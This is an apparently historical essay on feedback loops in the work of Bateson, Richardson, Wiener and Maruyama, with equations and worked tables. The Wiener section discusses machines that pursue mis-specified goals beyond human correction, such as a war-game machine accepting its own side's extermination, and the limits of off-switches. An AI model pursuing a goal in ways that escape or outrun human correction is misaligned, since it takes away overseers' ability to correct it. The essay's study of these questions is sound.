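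Bateson used the new vocabulary in his 1949 essay "Bali: The Value System of a Steady State", where he described schismogenesis as a "regenerative" or "vicious" circle. He took the word "regenerative" from communications engineering. A regenerative circle is a positive feedback loop in which an increase causes another increase at every link. A "degenerative" or self-corrective circle has at least one link where an increase causes a decrease.

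The second definition is slightly wrong, because two such links cancel out. If hostility reduces trade, and less trade increases hostility, the circle is regenerative.

Bateson added in a footnote, however, that in many cases the same physical circuit can be either regenerative or self-corrective, depending on its load, the frequency of the impulses passing round it and how long they take. The circuit with three sluggish stages is an example. An anthropologist who knows who reacts to whom, and in which direction, therefore still cannot tell whether the relationship will escalate.

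In 1958 Bateson wrote a new epilogue to *Naven*, in which he used the same ideas to correct the book. His example of runaway was a steam engine whose governor, the device meant to keep its speed steady, supplies more steam the faster the engine goes. He had to explain why Iatmul society had not run away in a similar way.

In his 1936 book *Naven*, Bateson had suggested that symmetrical and complementary schismogenesis might balance each other. He now considered this unsatisfactory, because two independent processes would be equally strong only by coincidence. He reasoned that too much of one must bring on the other, and he found such a connection in the naven ceremony. In a naven, a man celebrates an achievement of his sister's child, such as a first killing, by putting on women's clothes and playing the fool. He may also do this when his nephew boasts in front of him. The boast is a symmetrical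 challenge, and the uncle responds with an exaggerated show of submission, which is complementary behavior.

Bateson argued that such occasions could help to hold a village together. The uncle and the nephew usually belong to different clans, so when two clans are at odds, insults between such pairs should become more common, and so should the ceremonies that heal the breach. He also gave examples of the opposite correction. In one, two small boys behaved in a way that looked homosexual to their friends, who gave them sticks and made them fight.

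Bateson observed the uncle's response to a boast but not its effect on the village, and he conceded that proving the effect would take statistics on insults and ceremonies that would be extremely difficult to gather. He was also too confident when he called it a major error to have overlooked larger correcting circuits that the society "must contain". A society can survive with a positive loop whose gain is below 1, or one that stops growing when people get tired, and the 1949 essay lists fatigue among the possible limits.

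### An equation that makes rivals equal

The 1949 essay also tries to put schismogenesis into mathematical form. In 1939 Richardson had published, besides the equations in which each country fears the other's arms, a version for rivalry, in which each country reacts to the other's lead. Bateson took this version as a first approximation to symmetrical schismogenesis. Without costs or grievances, and with both sides reacting equally strongly, it is:

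dx/dt = K(y − x)

dy/dt = K(x − y)

Adding the equations shows what happens to the total, and subtracting one from the other shows what happens to the gap:

d(x + y)/dt = 0

d(y − x)/dt = −2K(y − x)

The total stays constant and the gap closes at the rate 2K. If K is 0.1 a year, the gap halves about every three and a half years. The side that is behind adds arms, the side that is ahead disarms, and they meet in the middle. There is no runaway even if the leader stands still, which may seem more realistic than disarming merely because it is ahead. The other side catches up and then both stop.

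Adding Richardson's costs α and β makes the result more stable. If the two sides' rivalry coefficients are K and L, the loop gain is KL / ((α + K)(β + L)), which is less than 1 if either side has any costs, no matter how large K and L are. With no costs, the gain is exactly 1, and constant grievances make the total climb by the same amount each year.

Richardson knew this. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quotes him calling the rivalry form "not an adequate description of the interaction between nations", because "arms races do occur", though he had no doubt that rivalry has some effect. Bateson seems to have missed the difficulty, since a little later in the essay he attributes "simple rising exponential curves" to Richardson's equations. The rivalry equations cannot produce such curves, although the equations for fear can.

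Bateson's description in words was better than the equation he chose for it. Boasters don't stop when they are level. Suppose each side aims at 1.1 times whatever the other has:

dx/dt = K(1.1y − x)

dy/dt = K(1.1x − y)

These have the same form as Richardson's equations for fear, with a defence coefficient of 1.1K and a cost coefficient of K. The loop gain is 1.21, so when both sides want to be ahead, they escalate without limit. They would not if each wanted only to avoid being behind.

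For complementary schismogenesis Bateson reversed the sign, so that each side's action depends on its own lead:

dx/dt = K(x − y)

dy/dt = K(y − x)

The total is again constant, but the gap now grows at the rate 2K. He liked this form because the two parties' actions automatically have opposite signs, as in domination and submission. It is a true runaway, and even the smallest initial difference decides who will dominate. Two exactly equal parties would stay equal until something disturbed them.

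The table compares the three kinds of reaction when A starts at 11 and B at 9. *K* is 0.1 a year in the first two rows. In the last row, each side has a defence coefficient of 0.3, a cost coefficient of 0.2 and no grievances.

| Each side reacts to | After 10 years (A, B) | After 20 years (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| the other's lead (rivalry) | 10.1, 9.9 | 10.0, 10.0 |
| its own lead (complementary) | 17.4, 2.6 | 64.6, −44.6 |
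| the other's level (fear) | 27.2, 27.2 | 73.9, 73.9 |

The two sides become more different only in the complementary case. Fear makes them more alike as they escalate, which fits poorly with a definition of schismogenesis as differentiation. Thomassen argues that schismogenesis is "equally about un-differentiation". Rival Iatmul clans, for example, stole pieces of one another's mythical history until their pasts looked much the same.

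The equations also allow a rough test of the squire's cricket. Bateson thought the opposite signs might explain why a little rivalry relieves the strain of an excessively complementary relationship. If rivalry of strength K and complementary behaviour of strength C act together, the gap changes at the rate 2(C − K). Rivalry slows the split, as he hoped, but reverses it only when rivalry is stronger. One match a year could not do that, so a disproportionate effect would need some other explanation, perhaps that the match changes how the squire and the villagers see each other for the rest of the year. His remedy for symmetrical rivalry does worse, because adding the complementary terms to a race driven by fear leaves the growth of the total unchanged.

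Bateson had joked in *Naven* that a love affair would grow exponentially if it never met with any setbacks, and he noted in 1949 that Richardson had since made the same point independently. By then Bateson had another reason to doubt the curve, because he thought that fights and love affairs tend to build to a climax and then subside. People may even stay in a contest they know is foolish because they hope for the release at the end.

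### Bali as a society without escalation

After finishing *Naven*, Bateson worked in Bali with Margaret Mead. They studied the village of Bajoeng Gede and took around 25,000 photographs, according to Monoskop's *Gregory Bateson*. Bateson wrote in his 1949 essay that "Schismogenic sequences were not found in Bali", and he recognised that this conflicted with Marxist and other theories that make opposition basic to society.

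Bateson's explanation began with small children. A Balinese mother would tease her child into excitement, but just as the child flung its arms round her neck, her attention would wander. If the child then threw a tantrum, she would look on with amusement or brush off its blows without anger. Bateson suggested that children learned from this to distrust any exchange that builds up. He found the same lack of climax in Balinese music, drama and storytelling. A narrator would stop after a sentence or two and wait for someone to ask a question about the plot.

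Balinese institutions seemed to prevent escalation as well. Two men who had quarrelled would register their quarrel at the office of the Rajah's local representative, agreeing that whichever of them spoke to the other first would pay a fine or make an offering to the gods. This fixed the quarrel at its present level without reconciling them. Nobody could compete for a higher place in the caste system or the village council, and a man who lost his council seat and later regained it went back to his old position. People even described war as a matter of avoidance. Villagers told Bateson that if two men quarrelled, one would dig a ditch round his house, and when the other came to fight he would find the ditch and there would be no fight.

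The evidence in the essay does not support such a sweeping claim. Bateson acknowledged that the mother and child do escalate for a few moments, and by the end of the essay he called schismogenic sequences "rare" in Bali instead of "not found". The Balinese kingdom of Karangasem had conquered the neighbouring island of Lombok in the eighteenth century, and he admitted that nobody had studied the psychology of that war. He based his picture of the older wars on what people said about them between 1936 and 1939. The village's ditch and rampart, and the deserted land between kingdoms, suggest that the Balinese once had reason to fear an attack.

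The village could also escalate against its own members. Its fines usually began very small but rose steeply if a man delayed payment. If he seemed to be defying the village, it raised the fine to an enormous sum and expelled him until he gave in. Bateson's material is therefore better evidence that the Balinese had many ways of lowering the loop gain than that they had no such loops. Bateson came close to this view, since he still believed that people everywhere tend to escalate and that Balinese upbringing muted this tendency.

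In the most original part of the essay, Bateson realised that schismogenic theory had tacitly assumed that everyone tries to get as much as possible of something simple, such as prestige or self-esteem. Most Balinese did not seem to live like that. They saved carefully until they had enough for a ceremony and then spent lavishly. When the village sold an animal from its herd, it had to get at least what it had paid, but it did not have to seek the highest price.

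Bateson connected this with Ashby's argument that a complex system lasts only if none of its variables increases without limit. An animal needs calcium, vitamins and oxygen, but too much can be as harmful as too little. Competition, however, can reduce people's varied needs to a single scale, such as money or power, which they then try to climb without end. If so, rivalry both frustrates people's aims and gives them worse ones, which makes the two accounts of danger difficult to separate. In his 1968 essays, Bateson put much more of the blame on conscious purpose itself.

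## Wiener on unstable societies and machines with fixed purposes, 1948 to 1964

In the introduction to *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener wrote that Bateson and Mead had urged him to devote a large part of his energies to applying cybernetics to society, because the social and economic problems of the time were so pressing. He declined, but he ended the book with a chapter called "Information, Language, and Society", where he explained why large societies are unstable quite differently from Richardson or Bateson.

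### Markets as games

Wiener began with the idea that communication holds a group together. A beehive has no nervous tissue beyond that of its individual bees, so if the hive acts as a unit, the bees must be exchanging messages. A human community, he argued, likewise extends only as far as messages pass effectively between its members. A group may have less information than the people in it if what one of them knows doesn't affect what the others do.

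Wiener then looked for homeostasis in society and was surprised to find so little. Many people, especially in the United States, believed that free competition supplied it, making a market work rather like a thermostat. They reasoned that if everyone tried to buy low and sell high, prices would settle down and the public would benefit.

Wiener replied that a market is a game, and that the theory of games published by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern therefore applies to it. The theory assumes that every player follows the most intelligent policy his information allows. This often leads to a definite line of play with two players, but frequently does not with three and hardly ever does with many, because the players gain by forming coalitions and nothing determines which coalitions will form or how long they will last.

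A small example shows the difficulty. Three people have £300 to divide, and any two of them can impose a division on the third.

| Coalition | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | £150 | £150 | £0 |
| B and C | £0 | £200 | £100 |
| C and A | £150 | £0 | £150 |

A and B start with an even split. C, who has nothing, offers B £200 to change sides. A, now left out, offers C £150, and then it is B's turn to make an offer. No division is safe, because whenever one player has a share, the other two can always take it and split it between themselves.

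Wiener wrote that such coalitions in business, politics and war usually end in "a welter of betrayal, turncoatism, and deception". If the players tire of this and agree to live in peace, the greatest reward goes to whoever picks the right moment to break the agreement. He concluded that there is "no homeostasis whatever", and that the results are booms and slumps, dictatorships and revolutions, and wars that everyone loses.

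Wiener's argument is weakest where it moves from games to markets. The example shows that nothing determines who gets what, but not that prices will swing. When thousands of bakers cannot organise, a high price for bread still leads some of them to bake more, which brings the price down. Wiener's reasoning fits cartels, parties and alliances better than the price of bread, and he gave no figures for any of them.

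Wiener conceded that few people are as clever and ruthless as the theory supposes. More often, he thought, knaves exploit fools, whose behaviour is about as predictable as the struggles of a rat in a maze. Advertisers and party managers already had opinion polls and audience ratings to help them predict that behaviour.

### Why villages correct themselves

Wiener thought better of the average person than this suggests. He thought most people were fairly intelligent about matters they see first-hand, and fairly generous about suffering they can see. In a long-settled village, they look after the unfortunate, keep up the roads and tolerate someone who has offended once or twice, since they will have to go on living together. A man who habitually takes advantage of his neighbours meets their disapproval everywhere and eventually has to leave.

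In a large society such a man can protect himself from hunger with wealth, from public opinion with privacy and anonymity, and from criticism with the libel laws and ownership of the press. Wiener considered control of the means of communication the most important of all the "anti-homeostatic factors". Profitable newspapers and broadcasters drive out unprofitable ones. The survivors belong to a few rich people, express the opinions of that class, and attract anyone ambitious for power. A country paper might still send reporters round the villages for gossip, but it bought its national news and political opinions ready-made. Wiener concluded that the State, like a wolf pack, is stupider than most of its members.

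Wiener was describing a lack of negative feedback rather than positive feedback. In the village, greed provokes disapproval, which restrains it. The city lacks this restraint, but that does not make greed produce more greed. Similarly, a house with a broken heater grows cold and stays cold, without any runaway effect. The £300 in the game also does not grow, however often the players betray each other.

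Wiener came closest to describing an amplifying loop when he wrote that the money-making side of the press tends to encroach further and further on its work of informing people. If wealth buys newspapers and newspapers bring more wealth, the encroachment could feed itself. But Wiener did not describe this full loop, and he attributed the trend partly to the rising cost of equipment.

### A worry that spreads

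Wiener had already described a runaway in the previous chapter, on mental illness. He warned that he was no psychiatrist and that his suggestions were speculative. He supposed that the brain holds a passing thought as activity circulating round a ring of neurons. Such a circuit can hardly stay stable for long. Usually the activity dies out, but sometimes it draws in more and more neurons, leaving the patient too few for ordinary thinking. The remaining neurons are then less active, so the expanding process can recruit them more easily. It may then spread from the circulating memory into the permanent one. A "relatively trivial and accidental reversal of stability" can thus destroy a person's ordinary mental life.

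Wiener used a comparison with telephone exchanges to explain why the collapse might come suddenly. If a call passes through five stages of switching, and each stage works 98 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of calls get through. If each stage works only 87 per cent of the time, about half fail. An exchange can therefore seem to work well until the traffic is very near its limit. Wiener thought that the human brain, with its unusually long chains of neurons, normally works close to such a limit.

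Engineers whose computing machine gets stuck in a circular process first clear its memory. If that fails, they shake the machine or give it a large electrical impulse, and as a last resort they disconnect the faulty part. Wiener compared these measures with sleep, shock treatment and lobotomy respectively, though he plainly disliked lobotomy. Each interrupts a vicious circle without requiring a change in what the patient wants. Wiener was applying the loop account of danger to one person's brain, although he had no measurements of a worry spreading through anyone's neurons.

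### Why he would not treat society

Some of Wiener's friends hoped that cybernetics would give people the control over society that physics had given them over matter. He thought they believed this was possible because they believed it was necessary, and he compared them to mice who agree that someone ought to bell the cat. He also asked who would stop power from returning to the people who wanted it most, even if his friends succeeded.

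Wiener also had two scientific objections. Social statistics cover periods that are too short, and adding more years does not help if conditions have changed. Figures for the steel industry before and after the Bessemer process, for example, do not belong in a single series. He compared this to widening a lens with uneven glass, which does not sharpen the image.

The other objection was that social scientists disturb what they study. An astronomer cannot disturb a star, and a physicist normally sees only the average behaviour of enormous numbers of particles. But an anthropologist's questions change the village, and an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset it. Wiener expected that results in the social sciences would never be accurate to more than a few decimal places.

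These are strong objections to Richardson's graph, which rested on five annual budgets, but weaker objections to his purpose. He hoped that people who saw where their reactions were leading would react differently, so his warning might be useful because it disturbed the behavior he was measuring, even though that would spoil the measurement.

Wiener had not changed his mind when he wrote *God and Golem, Inc*, his 1964 book on cybernetics and religion. In it he compared economics to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules. He pointed out that the first aluminium skyscraper would alter the whole future demand for steel. He accepted that cybernetic ideas applied to societies but wanted people to test them in engineering and biology first.

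### The spiral of weapons research

Wiener retold the ideas of *Cybernetics* for general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). The revised edition of 1954 contains an account of arms competition much closer to Richardson's, though without equations.

Wiener was writing about weapons research rather than stockpiles. Wartime laboratories had given the United States the atomic bomb, but they had also created the need to protect Americans from atomic bombs and from the radiation of their own new nuclear industry. He guessed that without the war, nobody would have had to worry about this for another twenty years. He also thought that every discovery reached other countries sooner or later. The only secret about the bomb that might have been worth keeping was that it could be built, because scientists who know a problem has an answer are already halfway to finding it. In the long run,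 therefore, a country that armed itself also armed its enemies, and each discovery created the need for another, in what he called a "vast apocalyptic spiral" with no end.

Here Wiener did describe a runaway. He expected the process to continue until it had used up the intellectual resources people needed for everything else, unless the country's leaders came to see what was happening. The United States was partly racing against its own earlier work, and he called its enemy, then Russia, even more a reflection of the United States "in a mirage".

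The argument does not establish that the loop's gain is 1 or more. Secrets take years to spread, and some countermeasures need less research than the weapons they counter, so the demand for new discoveries could fade. Wiener blamed the loop, but he also criticised the men who ran the research, calling many of them apprentice sorcerers who had started something they could not stop.

The same book describes a different kind of instability in a small three-wheeled cart, which Henry Singleton built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two photocells steered it towards a light, so Wiener and his colleagues called it the moth. (With its connections reversed, it fled from light and became the bedbug.) When they turned up the amplification, it swung from side to side more and more widely, like a patient with purpose tremor. A separate feedback loop held the rudder in position, and overloading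 this loop made the rudder shake when there was no light to seek. Strikingly, the rudder shook less when the cart had a light to aim at, so having a purpose steadied the machine. Both instabilities came from excessive correction, so they are not evidence of whether Wiener feared amplification in society.

### Wishes and literal-minded machines

In December 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*. He imagined a machine for governing that would gather information about production and public opinion and work out the State's best policy. Wiener feared that a group of people would use such a machine to control everyone else, or that politicians would come to govern just as mechanically without one. He was not afraid that the machine itself would seize power, because he considered it far too crude.

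Wiener wrote that Americans were proud of their "know-how" but lacked "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes ought to be. He told of an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but was interested only in the mechanism, not the music.

To show where this could lead, Wiener cited W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A father uses a magic talisman to wish for a sum of money. Soon afterwards a man from the factory where his son works brings him exactly that sum, as consolation for the son's death in the machinery. In 1954 Wiener thought that a machine unable to learn would be as literal as the talisman, so people had to examine its rules before letting it decide anything. He compared a machine that could learn to a genie let out of a bottle, because nothing obliged it to make decisions that people would accept.

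Wiener applied the same warning to armies, government bureaus and corporations, which use people as parts and will give the wrong answers if asked the wrong questions. By this reasoning, even a company without computers can, like the monkey's paw, carry out a request literally and cause harm.

### A purpose nobody can correct in time

By 1960 Wiener could discuss a real learning machine, a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. It scored each legal move on factors such as the number of pieces, their mobility and their command of the board, and chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it reviewed past games and changed the weight of each factor to fit the games that had been won. After ten to twenty hours it could regularly beat Samuel, although he was no expert and later regained the lead with some instruction and practice.

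The program changed how it played, while its definition of winning stayed the same. This probably explains why Wiener, in a chapter added to *Cybernetics* in 1961, described learning machines as literal-minded too. They could find unforeseen methods and still pursue exactly the goal someone had written down.

Wiener set out the danger most fully in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He was answering the claim that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it and must therefore always remain under their control. Samuel's program had already shown that a machine can outplay its maker. Wiener granted that people might always be able to work out eventually why a machine had acted as it did. But a machine may finish its task long before then, just as a car may hit a wall before the driver reacts.

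Controlling a machine is itself a feedback process, and it requires information as well as a switch. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because his body does not tell him what position it is in. The condition for safe control is roughly:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the damage is done

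In 1961, Wiener was not reassured by people who said that one could always turn the machines off, because a better switch shortens only the time it takes to act. They would first have to know when to act, and having built the machine did not guarantee that they would.

His most everyday example was a bottle factory told to produce as much as possible. Suppose it makes 10,000 bottles a day more than it can sell, and the owner finds out after six months. By then there are about 1.8 million unsaleable bottles, and the owner may be bankrupt. The surplus grew by the same amount every day and did not cause the factory to make more, so there was no amplifying loop. The harm came from a badly chosen goal and a late correction.

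(The tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener told again and again, does contain one. When the boy cannot stop his enchanted broom from fetching water, he breaks it in two, and then both halves fetch water.)

Wiener's more serious example was nuclear war. Programmers would have to train a machine on war games, because gaining experience from real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". In 1964 Wiener wrote that a machine set to win would accept even the extermination of its own side, unless the programmers had included survival in their definition of victory.

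He also gave reasons why they might leave it out. Generals, missile companies and even the clergy, who would miss the enthusiasm of a crusade, all had something to gain from believing that a country could survive a nuclear war. Officials could also avoid responsibility for a terrible decision by leaving it to a machine they regarded as objective.

### The missing correction

Wiener observed that people usually get what they want by comparing each intermediate result with what they had hoped for and turning back if necessary. They are part of the feedback loop. If they build the whole loop into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, they lose the chance to discover that they asked for the wrong thing. He would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over.

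This picture has two correcting loops. A fast one inside the machine brings the world closer to the programmed goal, and a slow one, which passes through people, brings the programmed goal closer to what they want. Disaster follows when the fast loop works well and the slow one is absent or late. Wiener made a similar diagnosis of large societies in 1948, arguing that they lacked the corrections a village relies on. His main complaint in both cases was missing negative feedback.

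Failsafe devices did not satisfy Wiener, because they guard only against dangers that engineers already know about. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding only because he knows that pumps explode. Wiener preferred to keep people involved throughout. A translating program could offer several versions of each sentence and let an expert choose among them. A second program could then translate the result back into the original language to check whether the meaning had survived, though he called this test necessary but not sufficient. He thought that a medical machine that completed its diagnoses without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths.

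Wiener sometimes overstated the problem. He wrote that the designer of a goal-seeking machine must foresee every step of the process. That requirement would make such machines nearly impossible to use safely, but his own handle and translator are ways of coping with steps nobody foresaw. His evidence was also thin, consisting of one checkers program, some folk tales and some imagined cases. He showed how a machine could do harm by pursuing its goal, but not how often this would happen.

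Wiener thought that societies could also pursue an outdated goal too faithfully. He held that each generation had to reconsider the purpose of its homeostasis, and he criticised both Marxists and believers in free enterprise for trying to stabilise a world that no longer existed. He made this argument in 1961 in a Soviet philosophical journal, *Voprosy Filosofii*, whose editors printed a much longer reply beside his article.

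### What Wiener feared

Wiener repeated his warnings about purpose from at least 1954 to 1964, in three books and an article in *Science*, often with the same stories. The cyberneticians therefore did not overlook the danger of machines that pursue the wrong goal, since Wiener, who named the field, made it one of his main themes. He also grew more pessimistic. In 1954 he advised readers not to take too seriously the novelist Samuel Butler's vision of machines conquering mankind, but by 1960 he believed that this catastrophe was coming "nearer and nearer" as machines improved.

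At least some later writers on AI seem to have reached similar conclusions without reading Wiener. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, expresses surprise at how strongly his 1960 article overlaps with what the forum's members had been saying about the risks of AI.

Wiener's case gives some support to the other half of the common history, that cyberneticians feared amplification. Steve Heims, a physicist who wrote a book about von Neumann and Wiener, said in his introduction to a 1989 reprint of Wiener's book that Wiener tended to see positive feedback as only disruptive and destructive. The spreading worry and the spiral of weapons research both fit that judgement. Heims thought Wiener had missed something, because later work in physics showed that a system driven far from equilibrium can settle into a new and more complex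 order.

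## Maruyama's case for studying amplifying loops, 1960 to 1963

Magoroh Maruyama made a similar complaint in *The Second Cybernetics* (1963), while Wiener was still alive. Maruyama was born in Tokyo, and as a postgraduate in Sweden he was puzzled that Europeans did not naturally think of change as building on itself. He saw the idea as inherent in Japanese cosmology and blamed the Europeans' difficulty on an education in Aristotle and Descartes. He began writing mathematical papers on amplifying loops for Swedish seminars in 1957, and the Italian journal *Methodos* published his "Morphogenesis and Morphostasis" in 1960.

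By 1962 Maruyama was "somewhat fed up", because Wiener's writing on loops that counteract change still dominated the field. He simplified the *Methodos* paper, took out the mathematics and offered it to American journals. Ten rejected it before *American Scientist* accepted it. Maruyama told this story in December 1987, by which time more than 230 publications had cited the article.

He called the study of deviation-counteracting loops the first cybernetics and the study of deviation-amplifying loops the second. By "second" he meant only a different kind, and it seems to have bothered him when other authors went on to announce a third and a fourth. (Second-order cybernetics is something else again, the study of systems that include their own observers.)

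The complaint was a little unfair, because Lewis Fry Richardson and Bateson had studied amplifying loops for decades, and Wiener had described the spiral of weapons research. None of the three appears in the article's reference list, which is mostly economics, biology and psychology. But Maruyama acknowledged that economists had used the idea before cybernetics existed.

### A city on a uniform plain

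Maruyama's main example begins with a large plain that is equally good for farming everywhere. An ambitious farmer happens to settle at one spot. Several others follow, and one of them opens a tool shop, where the farmers start to meet. Someone sets up a food stand next door. A village grows there and makes it easier to sell crops, so more farms open around it. The farms need industry, and the village becomes a city.

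A historian would never find a geographical advantage that explains the city's location, because there was none. Maruyama attributed the city's existence to the loop between farms and village, and only its location to the first farmer's choice.

The city also needs a hinterland to support it, so another city is unlikely to grow close by, just as nobody wants to open a swimming pool next door to an existing one. The plain therefore becomes less and less uniform.

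Under the second law of thermodynamics, an isolated system tends towards more probable and more uniform states. This growth of structure does not violate the law, because a plain that receives sunlight is not isolated, but Maruyama thought it did. He knew this argument and reasonably objected that it does not explain how the structure forms. That missing explanation casts no doubt on the law.

His conclusion about cause and effect has held up better. A scientist trying to explain why two people differ will usually look for a difference in their heredity or surroundings. Maruyama pointed out that there may be no large difference to find, because interaction between a person and their surroundings may have amplified a trivial one. He replaced the old rule that similar conditions produce similar effects with the rule that similar conditions "may result in dissimilar products".

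No randomness is necessary. If the loop gain is 1.1, a difference becomes about a thousand times as large after 73 trips round the loop. If the gain is 0.9, the same number of trips shrinks it to less than a two-thousandth of its size, so the old rule works.

The new rule depends on the word "similar". In a deterministic world, identical conditions still produce identical results, and a plain whose first farmer settles in the north already differs slightly from one whose first farmer settles in the south. But one can no longer assume that a large effect had a large cause. Maruyama's city is also imaginary, and he did not try to show how often chance outweighs the rivers and harbours of real plains.

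### Counting the minus signs

Maruyama also gave readers a way to tell an amplifying loop from a counteracting one. The reader draws an arrow from each quantity to whatever it influences, and marks it with a plus if the two change in the same direction or a minus if they change in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minuses (including zero) amplifies deviations, and a loop with an odd number counteracts them.

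The rule works because each minus reverses the direction of the change, so a second minus restores the original direction. Bateson's 1949 definition did not account for this.

Maruyama's diagram shows a growing city with seven quantities: people, modernisation, migration into the city, sanitation, garbage per area, bacteria per area and disease. Sanitation reduces bacteria, sanitation reduces disease, and disease reduces the number of people. Those three arrows have minuses and the other seven have pluses. Together they form four loops:

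| Loop, starting and ending with people | Minuses | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| modernisation, migration | 0 | amplifies |
| garbage, bacteria, disease | 1 | counteracts |
| modernisation, sanitation, disease | 2 | amplifies |
| modernisation, sanitation, bacteria, disease | 2 | amplifies |

In the garbage loop, more people produce more garbage, which breeds more bacteria, which cause more disease, which reduces the population. In the sanitation loops, more people bring more modernisation and better sanitation, which reduce disease, so the population grows further. The sanitation loops can also amplify a decline. If people leave, modernisation and sanitation suffer, disease spreads, and the population falls further.

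### What the signs leave out

The signs do not tell anyone whether this city will grow. Suppose that 100 extra people arrive, and that each loop then adds or removes some more. All four loops pass through the population, so we can add up their effects. The numbers here are invented:

| Migration loop | Garbage loop | Sanitation loops | Total after one trip | Final change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +60 | −50 | +20 | +30 | +143 |
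| +60 | −90 | +20 | −10 | +91 |
| +140 | −50 | +20 | +110 | no limit |

The diagram and its signs are the same in every row. In the first row the city amplifies the arrival but settles down, in the second it slightly counteracts the arrival, and in the third it runs away. Maruyama wrote that the behaviour of the whole system depends on the strength of each loop, but the 1963 article gives no method for comparing those strengths.

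George Richardson (1984), in *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity*, tried to supply a test for whether amplification or counteraction dominates. He worked in system dynamics, the method behind the computer models of the world economy in the early 1970s, and thought his colleagues talked too loosely about one loop "dominating" another. His test is to take a quantity that accumulates, such as a population, and see how a small increase in it changes its rate of growth. Amplification dominates if the rate goes up, and counteraction dominates if it goes down.

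One of his examples is a population *x* that grows quickly at first and then levels off:

dx/dt = ax − bx²

The effect of *x* on its own growth rate is *a* − 2*bx*. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.0001, the population levels off at 1,000. Amplification dominates until the population reaches 500, and counteraction dominates after that, although no sign in the diagram has changed. Maruyama described the same kind of change in words. In his example, profits pay for investment, which brings more profits, until income tax takes so much that the firm's capital stops growing.

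The test also explains why some positive loops settle down. Suppose people spend a fraction *c* of their average income *x*, and the government spends an amount *G*. Spending becomes somebody's income, and average income catches up with it over a time *T*:

dx/dt = (G + cx − x) / T

The term *cx* represents the amplifying loop. The term −*x* belongs to a second loop, easy to overlook, in which average income adjusts towards its current level. If *c* is 0.8, the second loop is stronger, and an extra £100 a year of government spending raises income by £500 a year and no more. Ashby had been bothered by a positive loop that died away, and in 1956 he used it to argue that feedback was inadequate for understanding complex systems. Others shared his discomfort. Richardson quotes a colleague's sketch in which a professor tells a student that positive loops cause exponential growth or collapse, but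 only sometimes, and at other times behave like negative loops.

The signs also don't show delay, although Maruyama mentioned that a time lag can make a counteracting loop oscillate. If disease strikes long after the overcrowding that caused it, the population may overshoot and then crash.

Even a single plus sign can be misread. George Richardson, in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, gives the example of an epidemic from which nobody recovers. When the infection rate falls, the number of sick people keeps rising, only more slowly, because new infections still add to it. Maruyama's diagram has the same fault. He wrote that a decrease in migration decreases the population, but if arrivals drop from 10,000 a year to 5,000, the city still grows. His statement is true only in the sense that the population is smaller than it would otherwise have been.

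### Coloured tissues

Maruyama thought that amplifying loops could also explain how an embryo becomes an adult. Biologists were puzzled that genes seemed to hold far less information than a full description of the body would need. He suggested that the genes need only hold rules for producing the body, and he invented a flat organism of square cells to show how this could work. Its rules are roughly these:

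- Green, red, yellow and blue tissues each start as two cells, and no cell ever dies.
- In each unit of time, a tissue adds one cell at each end if there is a free square next to it. Green goes first, then red, yellow and blue.
- An end grows straight ahead until there are four cells of the same colour in a line. Then it turns left, or right if it cannot turn left.
- If a cell blocks the way ahead, the end turns left if that cell is its own colour and right if it is another colour.

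By the 44th unit of time every end has stopped growing, and the four pairs of cells have become a fairly complicated pattern. Listing the colour of every square would take much more information than stating the rules and the starting positions. The process is deterministic, so the same start always gives the same organism. But someone who saw only the finished pattern could usually discover the rules only by trying every possible set. Maruyama therefore advised geneticists to experiment on embryos instead of making inferences from adults, and he thought the same applied to the study of history and mental illness.

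The model shows that simple rules can produce a complicated pattern, but it is a doubtful example of amplification. No tissue grows faster because it has already grown. Each adds at most two cells at a time, and the tissues influence one another mainly by blocking one another's growth. To demonstrate amplification, Maruyama could have moved one of the starting pairs by a square and compared the two finished organisms, but he showed only one organism. He also said that the interactions generate information. Whether they do depends on how one measures information, since anyone can reproduce the whole pattern from the rules and starting positions alone.

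### Vicious circles and useful ones

Maruyama's opening list of amplifying processes included international conflict and mental illness as well as the accumulation of capital, the evolution of life and the rise of cultures. He didn't return to international conflict. The article's closest example to an arms race is between moths and their predators. As the moths' camouflage improves, so does the predators' ability to find them. Maruyama presented this as one of several ways evolution produces new forms.

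Maruyama recognised that change can go too fast. If a small population mutates very rapidly, its new characteristics may develop before it can find surroundings that suit them, and it may die out. He thought evolution went fastest with moderate mutation in separate colonies that occasionally exchanged members, and that human cultures progressed in much the same way.

Maruyama also discussed vicious circles in psychiatry, such as when a person who loses confidence performs badly and so loses more confidence. He wanted the therapist to break this pattern and then start a new amplifying loop in a better direction. He was trying to direct escalation, whereas Bateson had mostly looked for ways to restrain it.

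A stabilising loop could be harmful. Economists had long argued that if the poor earned more, they would have more children and end up as poor as before. This is negative feedback, and policymakers took it as a reason not to try to reduce poverty.

In 1987 Maruyama complained that readers had missed his main point, that differences between the parts of a system are "indispensable, desirable, and increasing". This is strong evidence against the idea that cyberneticians in general feared amplification. It is weaker evidence about his colleagues, since he was protesting against what most of them studied. Later readers took up his more hopeful view. In *Restricted Complexity, General Complexity*, the French thinker Edgar Morin credits him with the idea that growing deviations make historical change possible, and gives the early history of Christianity and Islam as examples.

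### Myrdal and the well-aimed push

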